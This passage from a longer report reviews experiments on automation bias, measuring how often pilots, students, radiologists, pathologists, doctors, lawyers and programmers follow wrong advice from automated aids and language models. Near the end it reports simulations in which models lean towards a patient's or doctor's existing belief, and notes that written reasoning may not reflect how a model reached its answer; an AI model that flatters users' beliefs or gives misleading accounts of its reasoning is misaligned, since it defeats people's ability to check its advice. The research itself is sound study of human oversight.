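None of these laws and standards requires anyone to measure f, the rate at which people follow wrong advice. Psychologists began measuring it in the 1990s with simulated cockpits, and medical researchers have since run similar experiments with mammograms, patient histories and tissue samples. The published rates range from 7% to nearly 100%, partly because researchers count different things.

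### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Much of the early work came from Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map.

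Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them the aid could make mistakes, but the gauges and map were always right. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, the aid gave no prompt for six events that needed a response. Six other times, it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted.

On average, students followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, so f was about 0.65. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. When the aid gave no prompt, students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events (41%), while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aid made its users less watchful, but they still responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events overall, against 84 for the other group, because the aid helped them more on the ordinary events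 than it hurt them on the rest.

The aid's recommendations were right 94% of the time, but the students estimated 82%. They followed most of the wrong recommendations even though they believed that nearly one in five of the aid's recommendations was wrong.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs that shared a screen. They followed 54% of the wrong recommendations and missed 31% of the unprompted events, and pairs did no better than students working alone.

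Professional pilots train to compare instruments. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of airliners with computerised displays in simulated flights with similar automation errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the main event, in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

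Pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared, so an investigator who relied on their memories might have concluded that they had checked. The "virtually all" rate is for one very alarming message, and a pilot has more reason to act fast on a fire warning than on an odd fuel reading.

Aviation Today also cites a simulation by other researchers in which 75% of crews with an automatically sensing checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper checklist. This comparison separates the effect of the automation from the mistakes crews make without it.

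### Mammograms and hospital patients

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram where it suspects cancer. In 2004, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 film readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, together with the software's marks. They chose the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same films without the software's marks. When the software did not mark a cancer, readers who used it recalled the patient 21% of the time, compared with 46% for readers without it.

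Readers without the software still missed more than half of these cancers, so some of the cases it failed on were also hard for people. This is the shared failure from the earlier algebra. It happens because the films themselves are hard to read, so a second reader would only partly fix it. The two groups took part in separate studies, so differences between the readers may explain some of the gap.

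In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a score that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, and the researchers had made 12 of the scores wrong. When the score was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, the middle group 25% and the most experienced about 45%.

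Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists were still wrong more often than right. These error rates are slightly higher than f, since a radiologist can also give a wrong rating that differs from the AI's. Nobody rated the images without a score, so the experiment can't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misjudged anyway.

In a larger experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge from written cases whether patients' acute respiratory failure was caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this baseline by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by about 11 points.

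Some clinicians also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. With the biased model, this explanation recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could have been chance. The FDA's exemption assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is bad. The result is discouraging for that assumption, although a highlighted patch of X-ray is a poorer basis than a linked guideline.

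### Pathologists with a ten-second limit

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. Each participant assessed 20 images without help, then repeated them two weeks later with predictions from a working AI model. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown.

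The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of test. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates (7%), the AI was wrong and the person, who had been right alone, was wrong too. This 7% is not f, because the 560 include all the cases in which the AI was right.

The paper doesn't give the number of images on which the AI's advice was wrong, so f can't be calculated. If the advice was wrong on four of the 20 images, participants saw wrong advice 112 times, and the 38 switches would be 34% of those. If it was wrong on ten, they would be 14%. Either figure would look much worse than 7% in a safety case.

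Some of the 38 switches may have had nothing to do with the AI. Unaided estimates were off by about 14 percentage points on average, so a pathologist who estimated 28% in the first round could easily have said 23% two weeks later. The experiment had no group that did both rounds without AI to show how often this happens.

The AI improved the average estimate. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The AI round always came second, so practice may account for part of the gain. The result was less favourable for judging whether the sample passes 25%, which is what matters for the genetic test. People moved to the AI's side of that line 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and making one in 38.

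Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. They modelled each final estimate as a weighted average, and found a weight of 0.55 on the person's own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. If a pathologist first estimated 40% and the AI estimated 20%, her final estimate would be about 31%. That is still above the 25% line, so her nine-point change would not be counted as a switch.

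The pathologists could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's prediction a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of that difference would arise anyway, because someone whose first estimate was badly off will usually do better on a second attempt. But a weight of 0.30 on advice worse than one's own judgement still pulls the answer the wrong way.

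### Four numbers for the same behaviour

Suppose 100 clinicians each receive one wrong recommendation. Without it, 30 of them would have made the same mistake and 70 would have been right. With it, the 30 are still wrong, and 14 of the 70 change their minds and follow it. Researchers could report any of these results:

- 44% of clinicians acted on the wrong advice. This is f.
- The advice raised the error rate by 14 percentage points, compared with an unaided group.
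- Of those who were right at first, 20% switched.
- If every clinician also saw nine right recommendations, 1.4% of all decisions were switches from right to wrong.

The 44% belongs in the formula q × f, because a patient who gets the wrong drug is harmed whether the software persuaded the doctor or the doctor would have chosen it anyway. The 14 points are more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, provided the hospital also counts the mistakes that correct advice prevents.

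*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), a shorter account of the pathology experiment, defends counting only switches because this isolates automation bias from other biases. That is a good reason in psychological research, but for a risk rating the count leaves out people who would have agreed with the error from the start and so provide no check on it.

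Asking doctors for an answer before they see the advice can also change the result. A doctor who has just written down "heart failure" can compare that with the software's "pneumonia", and may not want to change her answer. In ordinary use she often sees the advice first. The two-week gap in the pathology experiment reduced this problem.

| Experiment | What was wrong | Result with the aid | Comparison |
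|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students | Wrong recommendation | 65% followed it | None |
| Skitka, students | No prompt | 41% missed the event | 3% without an aid |
| Skitka, students alone or in pairs | Wrong recommendation | 54% followed it | None |
| Mosier and colleagues, pilots | False fire alert | Virtually all shut down the engine | None |
| Alberdi and colleagues, film readers | Cancer left unmarked | 79% missed it | 54% without the software |
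| Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists | Wrong score | 80%, 75% and about 55% rated wrongly, from least to most experienced | About 20% when the score was right |
| Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians | Biased model | 38% diagnosed wrongly | 27% without a model |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists | Wrong estimate | 7% of all aided estimates switched from right to wrong | None |

Only the two rates for students following wrong recommendations and the result for pilots are direct measurements of f. All three are at least fifty times the 0.01 that would justify the Pentagon's two-step reduction for influential software that could kill.

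Reviews of clinical studies report much lower figures than Skitka's 65%, but the figures don't conflict because they measure different things. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that clinicians switched from right to wrong in 6% to 11% of cases, a figure that covers only switches. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes a wrong clinical decision 26% more likely, which is only the increase over unaided mistakes. If 20 clinicians in 100 would make a mistake unaided, about 25 would with the wrong advice.

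### What raises and lowers the rate

Workload is the best-supported cause of automation bias. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. Skitka's students had to track their target with the joystick while they watched the gauges. But automation bias also appears when people have only one task, and Lyell and colleagues suggested in 2017 that difficulty in checking the output may be enough to cause it.

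Time pressure should have the same effect as workload, and in the pathology experiment it partly did. With a countdown, participants gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.48, up from 0.41, and their own estimate a weight of 0.50, down from 0.57. They switched from right to wrong in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that these errors became more severe, because the estimates were 28 points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance.

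Other experiments disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on an aid. Rice, Hughes and colleagues found in 2008 that it did, while Rieger and Manzey found in 2022 that people relied on the aid less. One possible reason is that people under pressure take whichever route is quicker. Reading one number off a screen is faster than estimating the cells in an image, which may be why the pathologists relied on the AI. Someone who can see the answer at a glance may not bother to read the advice. A hospital that wants to know how time pressure affects its doctors' use of advice would have to test them on its own software.

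The effect of experience is also mixed. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong scores best, and the pathologists with over 15 years' experience relied on the AI less than newer colleagues, although only two participants had worked for under five years. But Mosier's research found that more experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission, missing problems that the automation hadn't flagged. A long career with reliable automation may teach a pilot to trust it, whereas most of the radiologists' careers took place without AI. Some of the experts' lower reliance may also have come from rejecting correct advice.

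Pathologists' confidence in an answer is a poor guide to whether the AI has misled them. Those who felt sure of their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt sure of their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more. Average confidence rose with the AI, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale. A hospital that sent only its doctors' uncertain answers for a second review could therefore miss some cases where the software had misled them.

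Accountability seems to matter if people feel it. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, which made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That finding came from an analysis after the experiment, so some pilots may simply tend both to check instruments and to feel responsible.

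Later laboratory work found that seeing an aid fail changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct advice does. It also found that some people who follow wrong prompts never check the other information, some check it but give it too little weight, and some look at a gauge that contradicts the aid without taking it in. A second instrument protects against the first problem if designers can get people to look at it, but it is less effective against the other two.

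### When following the machine is reasonable

Sceptics object to the word "bias". Skitka's aided students got more right than the unaided ones, and a student who followed every recommendation would have done well. The human-factors researchers Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator is complacent only if she checks a display less often than an ideal observer would. An ideal observer doesn't check everything, because checking takes time from other work.

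Checking advice can take a lot of time. In the earlier example, the insulin program was wrong once in 10,000 doses. If recalculating a dose takes 30 seconds, nurses would spend about 83 hours on checks for each error they caught. A hospital might pay for 83 hours of work to prevent a death. But a nurse with six other patients sees only hundreds of checks in a row that find nothing, so it is hard to call her irrational for stopping.

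The weight the pathologists gave the advice, 0.44, also looks sensible. If an adviser is as good as you are and reaches a view independently, it is best to give the advice about half the weight, as a meta-analysis by Bailey and colleagues (2023) roughly recommends. The pathologists came closer to this than people usually do, since people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice and so, on average, give it too little weight.

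This defence works less well for the pilots, who broke a rule that they endorsed about an hour later. They might reply that fire warnings are rarely false and that waiting to confirm a real fire is dangerous. The defence also works less well for Skitka's students, who only had to glance at a gauge on the same screen.

Where the defence succeeds, it shows that the operator isn't to blame for trusting a good aid. It does less to support the lower risk rating, which depends on whether she catches the aid's errors, regardless of why she misses them. The defence also implies that operators have good reason to be less vigilant as the software improves, so training them to be more rational wouldn't make them more vigilant.

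### What the experiments leave open

The software makes far more errors in these experiments than in ordinary work. It was wrong about half of the cancers in Alberdi's experiment and about a quarter of the mammograms in Dratsch's. Half of Alberdi's cases had cancer, compared with fewer than one woman in a hundred at a typical screening. Researchers include so many errors and cancers because a radiologist might otherwise have to read thousands of images before seeing enough mistakes to measure.

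It is hard to know which way this distorts f. People who see several bad recommendations in an hour may become suspicious and check more, which would make the laboratory figure too low. People also tend to miss rare things more often than common ones, which would have the same effect. But participants may think an experimenter who gives them a decision aid wants them to use it, which would make the figure too high.

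The stakes were also low. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and no patient depended on the pathologists' estimates. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have been less diligent than at work, and that they lacked the usual clinical background and other views of the slide. At work, a pathologist who doubts an estimate can ask a colleague. She is still under time pressure, but she can spend longer on a difficult slide and less on an easy one instead of facing a countdown on each image.

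Most of these studies lasted no more than a few hours. Skitka's students used the aid for just over an hour, and the pathologists saw 20 predictions. A radiologist who works with the same software every day for two years has time to learn where it goes wrong, but also to stop checking its output. If both happen, she may get better at catching its familiar mistakes and worse at catching new ones. An experiment lasting a few hours can't detect that change.

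## Experiments with advice from language models in medicine, law and coding

Each of those aids did one job, such as announcing an engine fire or scoring a mammogram. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, answers questions on almost any subject in fluent prose and can give reasons for its answers. Most experiments on how people handle its mistakes come from medicine or use reasoning puzzles. In law and coding, the evidence is better on how often the software makes mistakes than on how often people follow it.

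### Doctors who saw wrong diagnoses

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to judge the models' output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them and use their ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

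Physicians with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for those who received errors in three of the six cases. These averages understate the effect of the errors on the altered cases, because both groups had sound advice on the other three. If the whole difference came from the altered cases, the errors lowered accuracy on them by about 29 percentage points. That figure differs from f because it also includes the help that the other group got from correct advice on the same cases. The trial had no group without the model, so it can't show whether three good recommendations made up for three bad ones.

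Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) measured f more directly in a larger experiment, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice from GPT-4, with its own errors left uncorrected, in one of three formats.

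| Format of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed (f) | Accuracy compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5 points (could be chance) |
| Five diagnoses ranked by likelihood, each with a short reason | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (could be chance) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | +12 points |

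The ranges depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct. For the ranked list, "followed" means that the radiologist gave the top diagnosis.

In 2022, the FDA warned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer than a list of options. In this experiment, however, the list did worst. When its top entry was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis two to three times as often as radiologists who saw a single wrong answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others.

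GPT-4's errors were not all on the same cases in each format, though. Its plain answer was wrong on five of the 20 cases, the top entry of its list on seven, and its step-by-step answer on four. Some of the extra errors may have been on cases the radiologists would have got wrong anyway. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step format no longer had a significant advantage.

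The experiment also shows a weakness in the earlier arithmetic, which assumed that operators who reject wrong advice then do the right thing. Radiologists with step-by-step advice rejected about 70% of the wrong diagnoses. If every rejection had led to the right diagnosis, the group would have been right in at least 87% of cases and beaten GPT-4, which was right in 80%. But Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. This implies that roughly half or more of the rejections ended in a different wrong diagnosis. A low f therefore doesn't show that operators correct the errors they catch.

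### Doctors in a live consultation

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a GPT-4o assistant that follows the conversation between doctor and patient and displays possible diagnoses as they talk. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The assistant produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in 140.

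The researchers hid some of the suggestions, which gave them a baseline that most studies lack. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations, so f was 0.57. When it was wrong and hidden, doctors still made the same mistake in 19 of 47, or 40%. Most of f therefore seems to come from cases that mislead both doctors and software, a shared failure that an AND gate does not account for.

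Showing doctors a correct suggestion raised the share of diagnoses that matched it from 64% to 82%, an increase of 18 percentage points. Showing a wrong suggestion raised the share that matched it by 17 points, so doctors shifted towards the suggestion about as much whether it was right or wrong. In a study of this size, the increase for wrong suggestions could be due to chance.

The assistant still helped overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and these included the right one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without it. Most of the gain came on the hardest cases. On the easiest quarter, doctors did about 8 points worse with the assistant. That figure probably exaggerates the loss, because the researchers classed cases as easy if unaided doctors had done well on them in the same experiment, which includes cases those doctors got right by luck.

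One of the study's affiliations is the company that makes the assistant. The doctors also had no other references, so they could check a suggestion only from memory or by asking the patient more questions.

### Trials without planted errors

Other trials tested doctors using a model that made only its usual mistakes, with mixed results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well by itself. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a later trial in which 92 physicians worked through five complex cases. Those with GPT-4 as well as conventional resources did significantly better than those with conventional resources alone.

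*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, and they did not differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale. But if they had adopted a wrong suggestion in two cases out of a hundred, the notes as a group would barely have changed, and the comparison did not single out cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

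In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. GPT-4o and two other models, given the same descriptions directly, named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted those models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used their ordinary sources.

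A high f can't explain that gap, because the advice was mostly good. A user who forgets to mention a stiff neck may get a worse answer, and another who gets several answers may not recognise the good one. The model's error rate on test questions is therefore a poor estimate of q when ordinary people ask the questions.

### Puzzles and film questions

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They tested it with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

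In the first of three experiments, 359 people worked on seven puzzles, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to others. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

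| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but its users still scored about 51% on average, slightly better than people without it. Based on the same averages, it would have had to be wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles before its users did worse than people without it. An adviser can therefore be useful even when its users catch only one in five of its errors.

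The f of 0.80 includes people who would have given the tempting answer anyway, since those without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The chatbot also made people more confident (77% on average, compared with 65% without it), and their confidence wasn't significantly lower when they had received more wrong answers from it.

A 30-second limit made little difference to f in the second experiment. In the third, some people earned money for correct answers and were told after each puzzle whether they had been right. They followed 58% of the model's wrong answers, against 80% in the comparison group, and slightly more of its right answers than that group did. People can therefore learn to tell good advice from bad when they get prompt and certain feedback, but a doctor may not find out for months, or ever, that a diagnosis was wrong.

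In practice, an operator who is unsure can decline to decide and ask someone else, but most of these experiments leave out that option. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied it in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose details that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

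In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time with it. In the experiments without payment, people with AI advice answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, against 27.5% for people without it, so some must have got questions wrong that they would have got right on their own. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

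People who earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one asked for advice less and did better, but still did worse than people without the AI. When the advice appeared without being requested, people paid for accuracy got 14% right, compared with 27% for people without AI.

These experiments don't report f. They also represent an extreme case, because the advice was nearly always wrong and hardly anyone would knowingly keep using such a tool. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. If they do, an advisory system would make operators less likely to stop and call a colleague, which is a safeguard that a rating authority might count on.

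### Whether reasons help people to see errors

The FDA's exemption relies on clinicians reviewing the basis of a recommendation, but language models can give reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how a model's explanations affect people who can't solve the problem themselves. They showed high-school graduates difficult questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Each person judged eight answers and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people saw different kinds of explanation.

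| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that text | 66% | 51% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The full reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped people tell them apart. The argument in favour of the answer raised acceptance of both, but it raised acceptance of right answers much more.

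They recommend showing arguments on both sides, the only format that both raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. But each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so the fall in acceptance from 54% to 47% is about seven judgements and could be chance.

Together with the radiology experiment, this result is a little more encouraging for the FDA's approach than the results with highlighted X-rays in Jabbour's study. Step-by-step reasons seem to make people more willing to accept right answers without making them much worse at spotting wrong ones. Still, radiologists shown the reasoning followed 30% of the wrong diagnoses, and the high-school graduates accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

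Palod and colleagues also warn that the reasoning a model writes out is not a reliable account of how it reached its answer, so a clinician who finds no flaw in it may have checked something that had little to do with the recommendation. They cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Sources give the reader information beyond the advice itself, which an independent check requires.

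### Legal research

Lawyers often use software that searches a database of real cases and has a language model write an answer from what it finds. This reduces fabrication but doesn't eliminate it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 legal questions in 2024. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of answers contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

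These estimates of q are large. If a lawyer using the best of these tools let through 30% of its errors, about five answers in a hundred would reach a client or a court with a mistake. She could find out in a minute whether a cited case exists, but working out whether it supports the point may take an hour of reading, which is the work she bought the tool to avoid. She is therefore more likely to catch an invented case than a real one that doesn't support the point.

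Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI (which retrieves legal sources), or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the finished work. Compared with memos written without AI, those written with o1-preview contained somewhat more invented material, and those written with Vincent AI contained about the same amount.

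The errors left in a finished memo are roughly q × f, those the tool made and the student kept. A law firm cares about this number, but it isn't enough to tell whether Vincent AI's users were careful or the tool gave them fewer errors to catch. Planting errors, as Qazi and colleagues did with doctors, would show which.

### Code

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people programming tasks that involved security, such as encrypting a message. Participants with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts introduced fewer weaknesses.

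Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller effect in *Lost at C*, an experiment with 58 student programmers. Students who used a Codex-based assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than students without it. The tasks may explain the difference, since Sandoval's students wrote ordinary functions in C, while Perry's participants had to choose among security methods that many of them didn't know well.

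Neither experiment gives f, because people continuously accepted, edited and rewrote suggestions instead of taking or leaving a single recommendation. Unlike doctors and lawyers, programmers can check advice independently by running the code. Running it catches a program that crashes, but is much less likely to catch a login page that works for every honest user and also lets in anyone who types a certain string of characters. For security errors, f may therefore be close to what it would be without testing, though neither experiment isolates this effect.

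### Follow rates by field

| Field | Study and model | Wrong advice followed | Right advice followed | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 | 25–80%, depending on format | 75–94% | 2.5 to 12 points more accurate than unaided |
| Family medicine | Cusacovich and colleagues, GPT-4o | 57% (40% made the same error unprompted) | 82% (64% unprompted) | 12 points more likely to list the right diagnosis, after adjustment |
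| General diagnosis | Qazi and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o | Not reported | Not reported | 14 points fewer correct first diagnoses with planted errors |
| Reasoning puzzles | Shaw and Nave, altered chatbot | 80% (58% with pay and feedback) | 93% (92% with pay and feedback) | 25 points up when right, 14 down when wrong |
| Science problems | Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 | 47–58% | 60–75% | No unaided group |
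| Film details | Marcoccia and colleagues, Step 3.5 Flash | Not reported | Hardly any right advice | 18 points fewer correct answers |
| Law and coding | The four experiments above | Not measured | Not measured | Better legal work; code less secure or about the same |

Even the lowest rate, 25%, is 25 times the 1% that the Pentagon's two-step reduction would need. Most of these experiments used difficult questions, and some kept people from checking anywhere else, so f could be lower in a well-staffed clinic where doctors can consult references and colleagues. But participants knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

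### What may set this advice apart

The most common worry is that fluent writing makes wrong advice more convincing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, warns that people can mistake fluency and a confident, personal tone for accuracy or expertise. This is mostly conjecture. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the concern plausible but reports that none of the studies it identified had tested it directly. A direct test would show people the same wrong answer in fluent and in plain wording. The experiments on explanations varied how much reasoning people saw, so they don't settle the question.

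Language models' mistakes are also harder to predict because the models cover such a wide range of subjects. A pilot can learn over the years that one sensor gives false alarms in heavy rain, but a chatbot may draft a good contract and then miscount its clauses. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on part of this problem with 577 people. Participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simple diagrams or the complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded.

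Errors on simple diagrams did not reduce bids reliably more than errors on complex ones. People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, and people who had seen five bid 21. If the tool had kept making errors at the same rate, a chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents to the first group and 25 to the second. The bids thus fell by 6 cents when the value fell by 20. The comparison is rough because success also depended on how well people wrote their instructions, but it suggests that people adjust too little to a tool's error rate. These bids measure only willingness to use a tool.

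A chatbot has no published limit on how often it may mislead its user, unlike an aircraft's navigation receiver, and a doctor typically sees no error rate for the question she is asking. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians using ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Physicians who saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The missing error rate therefore seems to matter, although the trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the ratings.

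Unlike an engine fire alarm, which doesn't depend on what the pilot expects, a language model may also lean towards what the user already believes. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports simulations in which all six models diagnosed less accurately when the simulated patient was cognitively biased than in an ordinary conversation about the same cases. No human took part, so it is conjecture that doctors would fail to notice such an effect. But if a doctor types that she suspects pneumonia and the model's answer leans towards pneumonia because of that, she may take its agreement as a second opinion. This would raise c, the share of errors she can't see.

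### What carries over to newer models

The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. Marcoccia and colleagues put some of their film questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered correctly where Step 3.5 Flash had failed. All three still got the hardest question wrong. Newer models also don't improve on every kind of error. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, ran 500 emergency cases through GPT-5, changing only the patient's social and demographic description, and its decisions varied with the description at least as much as GPT-4o's.

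Follow rates should carry over better, because they depend more on people and on how the software presents its answer. In the experiments by Qazi and by Shaw and Nave, researchers planted the errors or instructed the chatbot to make them, so f hardly depended on how good the model was. The trial with ChatGPT-5.1 shows that trained physicians still missed errors that a warning could help them catch, but no group received error-free advice, so the trial doesn't show how much harm the errors did.

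As models improve, f could rise for two reasons. The remaining errors may be subtler, since developers can remove obvious ones more easily, and users who see fewer errors may check less. Both are conjectures, although the falling bids in the diagram experiment fit the second. If f does rise, a newer model could harm fewer patients and the case for giving it a lower rating could still be weaker, because doctors would catch a smaller share of its errors.

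## Risk scores in court: what judges did with them

Experiments with doctors and students last hours or weeks, but American judges had received statistical advice for decades before any of them tried a chatbot. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, and courts keep records of the advice, the decision and often what the person did next. Researchers can therefore study judges with years of practice, whose mistakes can lead to someone losing their job or their life.

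### What the scores predict

A pretrial score estimates how likely a person is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released before trial. The judge then releases her without payment, sets cash bail (money she must put up to get out) or keeps her in jail. A sentencing score estimates how likely a convicted person is to offend again. Judges usually see it in a report that corrections staff write before sentencing.

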